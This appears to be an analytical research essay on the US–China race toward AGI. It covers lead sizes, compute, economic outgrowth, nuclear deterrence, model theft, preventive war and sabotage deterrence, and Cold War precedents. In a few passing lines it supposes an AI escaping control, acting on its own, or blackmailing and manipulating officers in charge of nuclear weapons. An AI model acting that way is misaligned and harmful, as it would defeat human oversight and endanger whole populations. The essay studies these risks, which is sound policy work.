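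China might also fear an American superintelligence but not attack, because an attack could start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman accept that full American retaliation would be as great a threat to China as an American superintelligence, but they think Beijing might risk a limited strike in the hope that the conflict would not escalate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, although they think war would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. If fear of nuclear war deterred China, the United States might keep a moderate lead for some time. It could also extend that lead without rushing its own research by restricting China's access to chips, though Beijing would probably see this as hostile too.

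Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country that learned to align advanced AI would have good reason to tell its rival how, which would require neither a lead nor a treaty. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about *permissive action links*, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans as well. Sharing alignment methods would reduce the danger of losing control of AI, whichever country was ahead. It would do less about the danger of a coup, since a method that makes AI reliably obedient would also be useful to a dictator.

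## Can a lead in AI become power to dictate terms?

To dictate terms, a country with the best AI would have to keep or widen its lead, turn that lead into wealth or weapons, and use them to coerce a rival that has nuclear weapons. It could fail at any of these steps.

### What a few months are worth

The value of a lead depends on how quickly AI improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale, then compares each model's position with its training compute. It attributes any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a sixth each year.

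At that rate, a developer whose methods are six months behind needs about 2.4 times as much compute as the leader to train an equally good model. A lag of 12 months means six times as much, and a lag of 24 months means 36 times. If the current American lead of four to eight months came entirely from better methods, Chinese developers would need 1.8 to 3.3 times as much compute. These figures are very uncertain, because estimates of the rate range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. A developer six months behind could therefore need no extra compute or seven times as much.

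Much of the American lead may come from chips instead. By the same study's figures, five times as much training compute improves a model about as much as six months of progress at the frontier. Segal's figures give the United States about five times China's capacity, so Chinese developers with equally good methods would still be about six months behind, roughly where they are now. This comparison is crude, because nobody trains one model on a whole country's chips. But if it is even partly right, China could close much of the gap by getting more chips, without discovering anything new.

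Similar arithmetic applies to economies. If two economies double every year and one is a year behind, the leader stays twice as large. If they start out equal and one doubles every year while the other grows by 5%, the first is ten times as large after about 3.6 years. The ratio rises only while the leader grows faster, which will happen only if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger or the follower can't copy the leader.

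Faster growth also widens the gap that a fixed delay creates. If two countries' economies both grow by 3% a year, the one that is a year behind is about 3% smaller. If both doubled every month, the one a year behind would be 1/4,096 the size of the other.

### Could one country outgrow the other?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why growth might accelerate. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and those workers would produce still more, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and the leader starts twice as large as its rival, growing at 20% a year while the rival grows at 10%. After four years the leader would be six times as large as its rival, and six months later eleven times as large. The leader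 could become dominant this way without threatening anyone.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that fall behind can pool their resources. A country would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow all the others together. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution could take the US share to about 70%, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes every part of an advanced chip by itself. But if economies were doubling every few months, a government might accept a short-term loss.

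The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies already developed elsewhere. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI might show German workers how to build better robots, and Germany would then have the robots. Washington could stop this only by banning sales that made American companies rich. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its chip controls against autocracies. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth so dramatically.

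In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for RAND to find out when a temporary lead would become permanent. The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Each gap can enlarge the others. For instance, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more chips. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three months to two years. The follower eventually caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income became 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those cases involved an intelligence explosion.

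These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew values evenly from wide ranges. The range for how much AI progress speeds up further progress built an intelligence explosion into more than 60% of the simulations from the start. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and stays under control.

The follower caught up about 20% of the time whether it began three months or two years behind, although longer head starts made the hundredfold gaps more common. If this result is right, a government judging whether a lead will last should pay less attention to the lead's length than to whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

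### From better models to national power

Sytsma says that even a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance". In the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- **Economic growth:** AGI could increase a country's output and its capacity to manufacture.
- **Information:** a country could gain influence over what people around the world read and believe.
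- **Military capabilities:** AGI could help develop new weapons or make existing forces more effective.
- **Loss of control:** a misaligned AI could do large-scale damage, including to the country that built it.
- **Political effects:** changes such as mass unemployment could divide a society or weaken its government.

A country that builds AGI first could therefore lose power through the last two. Stokes thinks even the benefits are not automatic. Someone has to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes there may be none. A government would gain little from a weapon design that its factories could not build.

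In *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, emphasises the role of *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, in the rise of great powers. These technologies raise productivity only after they have spread through many industries, so he argues that the country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary engineers to use them, even if another country invented them. The usual explanation is that great powers rise by dominating innovation in the most important new industries.

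One of Ding's cases is America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimates that the American share of world manufacturing rose from about 15% in 1880 to 32% in 1913, while Britain's fell from 23% to 14%. Germany's reached only 15%, even though its companies made almost 90% of the world's synthetic dyes by 1913, which suggests that leading a new industry was not enough to match America's rise. Ding credits that rise largely to the spread of machine tools, which let factories in many industries make standard parts in large numbers.

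A more recent example is Japan, which many Americans in the 1980s expected to overtake the United States because its electronics companies were so innovative. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, which discusses Ding's book on the subject, explains that the United States could use computers throughout its economy because it had more software engineers and computer scientists. With fewer of these workers, Japan gained less from its inventions.

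If AI follows the same pattern, a six-month lead will matter much less than the decades of adoption that follow. China could come out ahead in adoption even with slightly worse models, especially in manufacturing. But AGI could break the pattern, because earlier technologies spread slowly in part because people had to learn to use them. AI that could do nearly all intellectual work could redesign a factory and train its staff, so a shortage of engineers would matter less. Companies would still have to build the machines, and managers and regulators would have to let the AI make changes.

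Armed forces face similar delays. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security experts for *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, and the experts often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared a military that has AI but can't absorb it to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

The same paper gives a reason to think a small lead could sometimes matter a great deal. Many military plans contain traps, moves that look good at first but turn out badly several steps later. If one side's AI can reliably plan ten steps ahead and the other's only eight, the first can set traps that the second can't see. An advantage that made little difference on most tests might decide a campaign. But planning further ahead helps most when both sides know the rules and each other's positions. In war, each side hides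 its forces, and a clever plan can fail because of an unexpected problem such as an impassable bridge.

Intelligence also has limits on the battlefield. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that defenders who spread out, hide and retreat when necessary are very hard to break through. An AGI might find the way through their lines that keeps the attacker's losses lowest, but those losses would still be heavy.

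### The rival's nuclear weapons

By 1913 the United States made more than twice as many goods as Britain, but it could not tell Britain how to govern itself. A country with such an advantage could then have hoped to build a larger army and win a war, but nuclear weapons have made that much harder. James Fearon uses North Korea to explain why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, and would be almost helpless against a great power if it had neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful ally. Its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has been unable to make it stop developing more.

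Even if the United States outgrew China a hundredfold, China could still threaten it with nuclear weapons. To remove that threat, the United States would need to destroy the weapons before China could use them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make both possible. The argument is strongest for submarines, which protect a country's nuclear weapons mainly by being hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensors tenfold, producing a century of progress by 2040. The US navy would then be deploying new submarines that could no longer hide as they were designed to. Better superconductors could make this possible, because these materials can make sensors extremely sensitive to the magnetic traces of a metal hull. Existing ones need extreme cold, which makes them awkward to use at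 sea, but AI might help find others that work at higher temperatures. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, also mentions ocean sensing as something AGI might improve.

Fearon replies that finding submarines is only part of the task. An attacker would also have to destroy mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons, all at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If there were 100 targets and each attack independently had a 99% chance of success, all 100 would succeed only about 37% of the time. For a 99% chance of destroying everything, each attack would have to work 99.99% of the time. The defender could make this even harder with cheap decoys.

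A cyberattack might avoid that problem, because a single flaw could disable many weapons at once. Fearon thinks countries could protect themselves by cutting nuclear systems off from outside networks more thoroughly and using printed tables of random codes. Disabled weapons could also return to service, so the attacker would have to follow up quickly by bombing or by overthrowing the government.

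Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Some newer missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country could add decoys until the defence could not keep up. It could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate government might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, much as traffickers already smuggle drugs. Another scholar suggested to Fearon that if AI could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, they could hide in large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior in North America or Qinghai in China.

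Fearon argues persuasively that a country with time to respond could keep some of its nuclear weapons safe, but he is less persuasive about how much time it would have. China would need years to build new submarines or disperse its warheads, while an American intelligence explosion might produce new ways to find them within months. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken existing nuclear forces for a while, and that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. He has no answer to an AI that could blackmail or manipulate the officers in charge of the weapons, though he considers such powers far-fetched.

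The attacker would also need time to build new sensors and interceptors, and the American president would have to trust them with the survival of American cities. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that beliefs could matter as much as the weapons themselves. China might give in to an American capability that didn't exist, or the United States might rely on one that didn't work.

If both countries can still destroy each other's cities, the leading country's power to dictate terms depends on what it demands. Fearon compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A ruling party that expected to lose power would accept a very high risk, so demanding regime change would be among the most dangerous things the leading country could do. It might have more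 success with demands about trade or a distant conflict. Taiwan is a harder case because China and the United States both care about it.

A country without nuclear weapons would have fewer ways to resist. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) warn in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that the European Union may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and losing much of its economic and strategic importance. A winner might therefore be able to dictate terms to its allies and to smaller countries long before it could do so to its main rival. Nuclear weapons also can't stop propaganda. Fearon thinks AI would help many groups spread distrust, but he doubts any government could use it to make a whole population believe what it wanted.

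### How quickly an advantage leaks

A lead also gives less power if the rival can steal the models behind it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters). Either government could try this. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first.

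If China stole the best American model but had a fifth as much compute, it could run only about a fifth as many copies. Theft would bring China's best model level with America's for a moment, but the Americans would keep improving theirs, and in an intelligence explosion the country with more compute could soon pull ahead again.

Rivals can distill a model without breaking into the lab's systems, and sometimes an announcement is enough to help them. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that solved harder problems by reasoning for longer, and published a graph showing how its results improved with more reasoning time. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later.

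These leaks could slow down just when they matter most. A company that kept its best model for its own research would give competitors no answers to copy and might announce nothing. Pruet and colleagues warn that a country might be unable to see important discoveries inside a rival's data centre. The company would lose sales by keeping the model private, but it might accept that if the model's research was worth more.

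Even a well-kept secret can be lost if someone else makes the same discovery. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, secretly invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange private messages without first sharing a secret key. American researchers who didn't know about the British work published the idea in 1976, so GCHQ's head start lasted only a few years.

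AI could make such rediscoveries more common. Pruet and colleagues point out that a good enough AI could find, without any spying, an algorithm or a trick of weapons physics that another country had kept secret. They also list code-breaking breakthroughs among the advances that could upset deterrence, because a country that couldn't trust its own communications might misread a crisis.

If a laboratory finds a way to break common encryption, its government could exploit the method alone until another laboratory finds it too. A competitor with similar models and chips might find it soon, but a Chinese laboratory with older models and fewer chips could take much longer.

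The advantage also shrinks as people switch to newer encryption. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are based on different mathematical problems from the older public-key methods, so a weakness in the old methods would not necessarily affect them. But even a few months' head start could be valuable, because governments could read messages they had intercepted and stored years earlier.

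## What leader and laggard do while the lead lasts

A country that may soon lose its lead has a reason to use it quickly. If the lead is growing, the rival has a reason to attack before it falls further behind. The closest precedent is the period between August 1945 and August 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not attack the Soviet Union, and it failed to stop the Soviet bomb project.

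### The American nuclear monopoly

According to declassified official figures, the United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Its power in the early years was less than these numbers suggest, because a team of about 40 people needed more than two days to assemble each bomb, and in 1948 only around 30 bombers could carry them.

Some prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Russell hoped Stalin would give in, but thought war would be worth it if he refused. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured an outright attack. *Life* magazine reported after his death that he used to say, "If you say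 why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" It dated the remark to 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

President Truman had moral objections. In 1948 he told advisers that the bomb was not a normal military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and in 1950 he publicly called preventive war "the weapon of dictators". He also had practical reasons to hold back. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

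American officers also did not expect the bomb to bring down the Soviet government. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. The committee thought the attack would not by itself force a surrender or seriously weaken the leadership's hold on the country, and would make most Soviet people more willing to fight.

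The monopoly did little for American diplomacy either. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make Soviet negotiators easier to deal with, but they gave up nothing in Romania or Bulgaria. Communists took full control of most of Eastern Europe over the next three years. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Truman responded by sending Britain B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, although the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted another ten months, until an airlift had shown that the Western powers could supply the city. The bomb did not make Stalin reopen the roads, though it may have helped discourage him from shooting down the transport planes.

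Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found a similar pattern in later decades. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), they examined about 200 military threats that states made from 1918 to 2001 to change another state's behaviour. Threats by nuclear powers succeeded about 20% of the time, and threats by other states about 32%. They argue that a nuclear attack would usually do the attacker far more harm than the demand was worth, so the target doesn't believe the threat. Nuclear powers may also make harder demands, so the figures don't prove that the weapons are useless for coercion. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that in crises between two nuclear powers, the one with more warheads won more often.

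American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most likely date of the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the following month, with help from spies in the American project.

Interest in preventive war grew after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg shows that many American officers and officials took the idea seriously in the early 1950s, because the United States was still far ahead but expected to lose its advantage. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but he decided against it. Trachtenberg also found that American policy followed the military balance. It was cautious in 1950 and 1951, when officials felt unready for a world war, and became more aggressive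 as rearmament took effect.

### How far the comparison goes

The precedent is some evidence that a leader may hold back even when it expects to lose its lead. It also suggests that a leader can badly misjudge how long its lead will last. China could surprise the United States as the Soviet Union did, especially if it stole the models or methods it lacked.

But Truman could use his advantage only by killing huge numbers of people. A government with far better AI might have gentler options, such as disabling an enemy's communications, and could find them easier to justify. In *AI 2027*, the president wants to defeat China without firing a shot. A monopoly on the bomb also did little to speed up the invention of the next weapon, while an intelligence explosion could make a lead in AI grow by itself. The leader would then lose less by waiting, and the laggard would have more reason to fear the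 delay.

An American president would also have more reason for restraint than Truman had, because China can bomb American cities now and the Soviet Union could not in the 1940s. A war would therefore be more dangerous for the United States, unless AI removed that threat.

AI also has many more uses than a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars generally reject the term "arms race" for the competition as a whole, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military AI. China would resist a demand to give up advanced AI more strongly than the Soviet Union would have resisted a demand to give up the bomb, because China would lose much of its future economy and not just a weapon.

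### When attacking looks better than waiting

War destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon set out the puzzle of why countries fight anyway in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two countries are dividing a prize worth 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy something worth 0.2 to each. Each therefore expects 0.3 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 0.3.

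One reason they might fight anyway is that a country can't always commit to keeping a bargain. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this can lead to war when power shifts quickly and by a large amount, even if both sides know each other's strength. Suppose the laggard will soon be so weak that it can hope for a share of at most 0.2. The leader may promise it 0.35 for ever, but nothing would stop the leader from cutting that share later. If the leader can't hand over enough today to make up for the loss, the laggard does better by fighting now for 0.3.

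Nuclear weapons change the result. If war lowers the laggard's payoff by 0.9, fighting yields 0.5 − 0.9, or −0.4, so the laggard does better to wait for 0.2. Fighting would yield only 0.1 even if victory were certain.

A ruling party might still choose war if it expected its rival to destroy the party. Its leaders could lose their freedom or their lives, which they might count as much worse than getting none of the prize. If they valued that outcome at −0.5, even a nuclear war worth −0.4 would look slightly better. By this logic, American talk of overthrowing the Communist Party is more dangerous than talk of staying ahead. A Chinese lead would give Washington the same incentive for war if Americans expected Beijing to take over their government.

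Sabotage is a more likely choice than all-out war. Suppose sabotage has a 40% chance of preserving the present balance, which is worth 0.5 to the laggard, and otherwise leaves the laggard with 0.2. Without escalation, its expected value is 0.32. Sabotage is better than waiting if the laggard puts the chance of it leading to nuclear war below about 17%. These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate how a government that would never start a nuclear war might still take a serious risk of one.

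Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that an adversary may doubt three things: that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. If Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of all three would be one in eight. If they would end up with nothing in that case and keep 0.5 otherwise, waiting would be worth about 0.44, compared with 0.3 for even the less damaging war. That war would look better only if they put the combined chance above 40%.

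A laggard may also expect to catch up. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. An attack would interrupt the research China hoped to copy. But Mueller also recalls Japan's decision in 1941 to start a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, and Japanese leaders thought their position would only get worse. Chip controls could create a similar fear in Beijing if they worked well enough, though China, unlike Japan in 1941, would have to consider nuclear retaliation.

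Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, which makes preventive war less likely. Such disbelief may have helped keep the peace so far, but that protection is weakening now that writers in *Qiushi* and American officials discuss superintelligence openly.

The laggard could also respond by racing harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to explain why fear of disaster might not prevent this. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't attack will probably survive. Suppose a first strike has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy. Ignoring the cost of preparation, the strike makes sense only if victory is worth more than a ninth of the damage from failure. If the possible damage doubles, victory must be worth twice as much.

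In the model, a race to AGI is different because a country that waits is no safer. Its rival will build AGI anyway, with the same risk of catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision whether to race. This conclusion depends on assuming that the rival will go ahead and that whoever gets AGI will dominate completely. If one side's restraint made the other more likely to stop, the size of the catastrophe would affect that decision.

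### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that threats of sabotage could prevent such a race. It calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after *mutual assured destruction*, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, any country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. They might start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this is meant to deter both sides from trying.

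Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, break the argument into steps: superintelligence would let one country dominate the world; China would rather risk war than be dominated; the United States would rather accept limits on its AI than fight China; and the two would therefore settle for slower development. They doubt several of these steps. They also list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and ask whether each would hold for AI.

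| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| A launch is a clear line to respond to | No, because AI improves in small steps |
| Each side can see an attack coming | No, because a country may be able to hide a project or its abilities |
| The victim knows who attacked | No, because AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The victim can still strike back | Unclear |
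| Retaliation is almost certain to work | Unclear, because developers could rebuild or move their work |
| The weapons are hard to lose control of | Unclear, because AI might act on its own |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet |

A defender of the MAIM proposal replied under the article that there is one clear line, which a country would cross by setting thousands of AI systems to do AI research without people. These systems would probably take months to produce a decisive lead, giving rivals time to notice and interfere. But the line is less clear in practice because AI is taking over the work gradually. A company whose AI does half of its research has not crossed it, and foreign spies might struggle to tell when half becomes nearly all. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the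 proposal suggests.

Other critics think MAIM could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other's progress obsessively and might attack because of a misunderstanding. In an earlier essay, he and two colleagues called this situation "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which was stable because neither side could gain by attacking first. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to attack first.

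A threat of sabotage might also fail because the other side can threaten something worse. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Retaliating in kind would be safer but might not deter a laggard. As Mueller explains, a country that is losing the race could gladly accept damage to its own AI if the leader's AI suffered more.

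These objections are strongest against MAIM as a stable system that both countries could rely on, and weaker as evidence that nobody would try sabotage. A covert attack could appeal to a frightened government because its rival might not know whom to punish, and a delay of a few months could seem worth having if the leader was about to pull away. Each attack would be a gamble, and the leader would have good reason to repair the damage and hide its next project better.

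### Would the leader attack?

A leader can also start a preventive war to stop others from catching up. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, examined three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely in all of them, but more likely if a country with a monopoly on AGI wanted to keep it than if a country without AGI wanted to prevent a monopoly. This fits the American experience, since von Neumann and the officials in Trachtenberg's study belonged to the side that was ahead.

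China has been in the laggard's position before. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking its nuclear programme, and the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about cooperating. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border, a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react if his country attacked Chinese nuclear sites. China had only a few weapons by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack either.

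Countries have been more willing to attack enemies that lack nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The record suggests that a leader in AI would be more willing to attack a weaker country's project than China's or America's.

Some Americans nevertheless want to keep the option open. In the CNAS report of August 2026, Stokes recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project. He thinks a Chinese breakthrough could come as a surprise and wants Washington to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and, in the extreme, military strikes on the data centres, possibly before China reaches AGI. Stokes asks the government to study such strikes and weigh the risk of general war, although OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese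 AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written summary of the news coverage, gives the impression that CNAS called for an attack.

Iran has already attacked data centres in a conventional war, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Unlike China, neither country has nuclear weapons. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking Chinese data centres because of what China might do with them later would be "the height of recklessness".

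An exercise could discourage an attack by showing American officials how badly it might go. It could also alarm Chinese leaders, who may see little difference between studying a strike and preparing one. They would then have more reason to hide their research, which would make American officials less certain of how advanced it was.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to show how two countries could end up sabotaging each other even though both would prefer not to. His basic model is another prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation brings the highest economic growth but each country is tempted to sabotage the other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes the conflict worse. So does playing the game repeatedly, even though repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheats. Cooperation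 becomes possible only when Root adds growing dangers that both countries share, such as AI escaping control or spreading to terrorists. A separate RAND model similarly suggests that both countries have an incentive to speed up until they find ways to coordinate.

The results of these models depend on their assumptions, and different scores would change them, as happened in Katzke and Futerman's model. If sabotage usually failed or brought severe retaliation, it would no longer be the better response to every choice the other side could make. Root's result does suggest that the incentives could change without either country trusting the other, if each came to fear the technology more than it feared its rival.

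### Making restraint believable

The leader could lower the risk of attack by convincing its rival that it would not abuse its advantage. The United States tried something like this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. America offered to give up its bombs, but only after a system of inspection and control was working. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own project and open itself to inspectors while the Americans were still armed, and it refused.

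Aschenbrenner's offer to leave China alone once America has won would also be hard to believe, for reasons Patell and Guest explain. A government can give itself more to lose by breaking its word, for example by making the promise publicly, but that loss may look small beside the gains from dominating a rival. If AI made the economy grow enormously, even a very large financial penalty could become trivial. A new president might also want different things, or the same one might become more ambitious as dominance came within reach.

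Promises from the White House might not be enough, since private companies build American AI. Chinese leaders may not see much difference between those companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite a study of Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

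Patell and Guest therefore look for ways a leader could back its promises with limits on what it can do. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow, or use hardware that prevents them from having certain abilities. The most binding options are speculative and depend partly on technology that doesn't exist. But if Chinese leaders already doubted that America could or would destroy their government, even an imperfect promise that modestly increased their trust might keep them from attacking. The promise might also need to last only until China caught up.

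Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to rely on resilience instead of trust. Each would spread out and protect its data centres, improve its intelligence about the other and keep its AI from falling far behind. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) similarly puts surviving the transition to AGI ahead of winning the race. Mazarr's plan suits the future he expects, in which superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, so no single moment gives one country an overwhelming advantage. In a fast intelligence explosion, protected data centres would do little to reassure a rival that was falling further behind every month.

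Protecting AI projects can make a rival's choices more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a country determined to stop one would have only missiles left. That is why supporters of MAIM want each side to leave its projects somewhat vulnerable. But an American president would then have to ask companies to make their most valuable property easier for China to damage, and a Chinese leader would have to accept the same risk from the United States.

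## Did losing the technology race bring down the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in computing when it dissolved in December 1991. Amodei's hope of an "eternal 1991" refers to that year, and the Soviet collapse is the closest precedent for people who expect defeat in AI to bring down a government. The technology gap helps explain why Moscow gave up the Cold War, but it explains much less about why the Communist Party lost power and very little about why the country broke into fifteen countries.

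### The case for technology

Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and the rate halved between 1975 and 1980. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) argues that this decline left Moscow little choice but to change its foreign policy. The CIA estimated, probably too generously, that the Soviet economy never exceeded 57% of the size of the American one. Yet it supported a superpower's armed forces, which took 15–20% of national output, two to four times the American share depending on the estimate. Gorbachev later wrote that 20 of the 25 billion roubles the state spent on science went to military research.

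The gap was widest in computers. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers and American ones made 8.7 million, about 170 times as many. This alarmed Soviet generals because the newest American weapons used chips to find their targets. The historian Chris Miller writes in *Chip War* that Soviet officials feared such weapons might disable even their nuclear forces without a nuclear attack. In his account, the Soviet leaders Reagan faced believed they had already lost the arms race. Some senior officers wanted a crash programme in microelectronics, like the one that had produced Soviet hydrogen bombs and missiles in the 1950s. But the Soviet economy was growing at its fastest in the 1950s, and by the 1980s it could hardly pay for another such programme.

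Soviet policy made the gap harder to close. At Zelenograd, the centre of the chip industry near Moscow, managers told engineers to drop a design of their own and copy an American chip, according to Asia Times (2022). Copying guaranteed a lag because the number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years. A copy that took four years to reach production had a quarter as many as the newest American chip. The Soviets also stole military secrets, but about half were too advanced for their planners to use, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *In Russia, the Chips are Down*. American chipmakers also had a huge civilian market, while Soviet chipmakers depended mainly on military orders. Miller called the civilian market critical to the industry's economics in a Freethink interview on Big Think.

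Western governments tried to preserve their technological lead. From 1950, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries. The Soviet Union still obtained some restricted goods. In the early 1980s, for example, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold it machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. But a few such purchases could not replace access to the world economy, which was becoming more valuable as Western and Japanese companies shared research and spread production over many countries, especially in computers, electronics and aerospace. Soviet factories had to get nearly all their parts from within the Eastern bloc.

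The Cato Institute points out that the Soviet Union had never come close to technological parity, yet other countries treated it as America's peer throughout the Cold War. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that isolation had become far more expensive. This may explain why the technology gap mattered so much in the 1980s. Moscow could reduce its isolation only by persuading the West to relax its controls, which required a less threatening foreign policy.

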